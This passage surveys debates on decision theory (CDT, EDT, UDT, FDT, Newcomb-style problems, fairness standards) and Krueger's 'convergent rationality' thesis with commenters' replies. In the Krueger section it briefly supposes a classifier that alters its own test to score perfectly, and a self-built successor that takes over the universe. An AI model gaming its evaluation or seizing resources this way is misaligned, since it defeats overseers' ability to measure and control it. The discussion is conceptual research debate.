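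Some of the disagreement may also be over questions that have no true answer. A commenter replying to Dai distinguishes questions whose true answer takes a lot of computation to find from questions that people can settle only by deciding what they want. The commenter puts the choice of an updateless agent's prior in the second group. With more computing power, the agent could work out what follows from each prior, but not which prior to use.

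### Letting results decide

To find the correct decision theory, a machine would need a standard for comparing theories. Logical decision theorists often judge them by their results.

A predictor can make any decision theory look bad by penalising the agents who hold it. Reversing the rewards in Newcomb's problem wouldn't do this. If the predictor filled box B only when she expected two-boxing, agents following CDT, EDT or FDT would all see the change and take both boxes.

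Restricting the comparison to fair problems would exclude such penalties, but CDT and FDT have different standards of fairness, and the choice of standard largely determines which theory wins. People who reject CDT's standard must still decide what an agent's results may depend on. If they may depend on predictions of what the agent would do in the situation it now faces, Newcomb's problem is fair and one-boxers win. If they may also depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise, Omega's coin toss is fair too, which favours UDT.

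Even this last standard doesn't guarantee that UDT agents do best. No-mega's problem is fair by UDT's own standard, because No-mega also responds only to what an agent would do. But a UDT agent with a policy of paying Omega doesn't get No-mega's $10,000.

Even if everyone agreed on a list of fair problems and looked at how people had fared, they would still have to say what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, and the theories disagree about this. Imagine a CDT agent, an EDT agent and a UDT agent reading the same long record of Newcomb problems and termite letters, with a 99% accurate predictor for the boxes and an infallible one for the letters.

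| Reader | Comparison it makes | Newcomb record | Termite record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | the act taken and the other act, with everything outside its effects unchanged | two boxes better by $1,000 | refusing better by $1,000 |
| EDT | people in the same visible position who acted differently | one box better by $979,000 | paying better by $999,000 |
| UDT | everyone with one policy and everyone with the other, including those who got no letter | one box better by $979,000 | refusing better by $990 |

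Each agent finds that its own theory gives the better advice in both kinds of case. The agents may still use the record to correct false beliefs about how accurate the predictors are, and the CDT agent may be persuaded to bind itself before its next scan. But nothing in the record can persuade the CDT agent that taking both boxes in the past was a mistake.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* claims that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. The circularity in the table gives this view some support but doesn't establish it, because people can reason in the same kind of circle about evidence. Someone who expects every pattern to reverse will treat a long run of failed predictions as a sign that the next will succeed. Yet few people conclude that there is no fact about whether expecting reversals is a good way to predict things.

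The theories may also answer different questions. According to one commenter, Paul Christiano thinks that the disagreement is mostly about what question decision theory should answer, and that updateless theories are obviously better suited to building AI than CDT or EDT. A causal decision theorist might agree about how to design a machine before a predictor scans it, and still say that a person standing in front of two boxes should take both. Reflection could then lead everyone to the same answer to each question, but an agent would still need to know which question to ask when it has to act.

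### Convergent rationality

David Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019) examines a more general idea, that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more intelligent. By "rational" he means, roughly, that they choose acts for their effects. He considers a program that learns to classify examples and is scored on accuracy. Some examples are ambiguous, so even a perfect classifier can't score 100%. If the program could alter the test so that every example belonged to the same class, it could get a perfect score. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they can. A strong version of the thesis predicts that they would start to with enough capacity and enough pressure to improve.

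Krueger suspects that this is wrong and that there are limits self-improvement won't cross. He compares self-improvement to counting. Repeatedly adding 1 to a whole number gives larger and larger numbers but never reaches ω, the first infinite ordinal number. To get to ω + 1, one must already be at ω. Similarly, an agent might keep improving without ever endorsing a qualitatively different form of reasoning. He gives the example of a CDT agent that wants to become a UDT agent but can't, because "you have to have been UDT all along". It becomes Son-of-CDT instead.

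In the comments, a user called dxu argues that reflection removes most departures from rationality. Suppose a programmer makes an agent permanently certain that 51 is prime. If the agent builds a successor, it has no reason to write this belief into the new machine, because it thinks any intelligent agent will discover that 51 is prime. The successor will do the arithmetic and find that 51 is 3 × 17. A self-defeating preference can disappear in a similar way. If an agent dislikes an outcome, and disliking it makes it more likely, the agent has a reason to build a successor that doesn't mind it.

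The arithmetical error disappears because the agent leaves the question open for its successor. But a CDT agent won't let its successor decide how to treat old predictions, so the successor will be less like an FDT agent than dxu suggests. All of dxu's examples also concern almost entirely rational agents, as dxu acknowledges, so they may not apply to agents as inconsistent as people.

Another commenter thinks that generally no systematic force pushes an AI towards particular goals or inclinations, but listed several exceptions after reading dxu's examples. One is that an AI that programs its own successors may favour inclinations that are easy to program, debug and reason about. Such an AI might prefer a simple decision rule to FDT, since nobody has a general method for constructing the graph FDT uses.

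Rohin Shah thinks the thesis holds only to the extent that people build goal-directed agents, and gives Google Maps as an example of a system it doesn't apply to. Krueger replies that nobody really knows. He thinks even a goal-directed agent might not become highly rational if its designers restricted the hypotheses it could consider. Agents that pursue goals could still differ over whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, so the thesis could be true even if their decision theories did not converge.

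Some apparently irrational traits might survive self-modification in an altered form. One commenter imagines an agent that cares only about the next hour and builds a successor that cares only about the first hour after the successor's creation. Long afterwards, the successor has taken over the universe and devotes its resources to time travel and to worrying that its clock is wrong. Son-of-CDT is also tied to the moment of its creation. Krueger agrees that some traits would survive this way, but he thinks a completely short-sighted agent, which considers only its current decision, probably wouldn't build a successor.

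He adds that random changes and competition may lead AIs to decision theories that they wouldn't adopt deliberately. A copying error might turn one of many Son-of-CDT agents into an FDT agent, which none of them would have chosen to become. If predictors with old scans were common, this agent would grow richer than the others and could make more copies of itself. In a world of many No-megas, the same process might favour agents that refuse to pay Omega. But this process depends on copying errors, and an intelligent agent that wants its successors to keep its decision rule has a reason to check every copy for them.
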